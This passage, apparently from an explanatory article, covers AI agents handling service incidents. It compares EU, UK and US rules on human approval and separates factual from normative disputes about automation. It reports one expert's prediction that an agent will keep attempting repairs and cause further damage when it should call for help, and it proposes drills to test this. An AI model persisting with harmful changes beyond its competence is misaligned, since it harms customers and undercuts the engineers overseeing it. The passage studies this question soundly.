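| DORA | Financial firms in the EU | Yes, with ultimate responsibility at the top of the firm | Yes, though not necessarily by a person, and afterwards in an emergency |
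| British operational resilience rules | Banks, payment firms and others | Yes, for the continuity of important services | No |
| CISA's joint guidance | Nobody, because it is voluntary | Recommended | No, but it recommends points at which a person intervenes |

### Disagreements about facts and about responsibility

Tane and Hochstein disagree mostly about facts. Tane expects an agent to call for help when it can't solve an incident, while Hochstein expects it to keep trying and do more damage. A team can test these predictions in a copy of its service by introducing faults that no runbook covers. It can then count how often the agent stops after its first failed repair and how often it leaves the service worse than before.

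Whether agents make fewer harmful changes than engineers is also a factual question. The answer may differ between a restart and a database repair, and it will change as models improve. A team can run drills with planted errors to test whether reviewers catch wrong proposals. It can also check how often business knowledge matters by examining past cases where engineers refused a repair that looked correct in the telemetry.

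Other disagreements would remain even if agents never misread a graph. Somebody has to decide whether the shop may risk charging customers twice to end an outage sooner. The company also has to decide whether to blame an engineer who had three minutes to review an incomplete request and wrongly approved it, and who is responsible when an action allowed by its standing rules causes harm. Test results can inform these decisions, but they can't settle who should make them.

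Someone who wants a human to approve every change because they think agents are unreliable should accept automatic restarts once tests show that the restarts are safe enough. Someone who wants human approval because they believe only a person may take risks on customers' behalf can accept all the test results and still reject automatic restarts.
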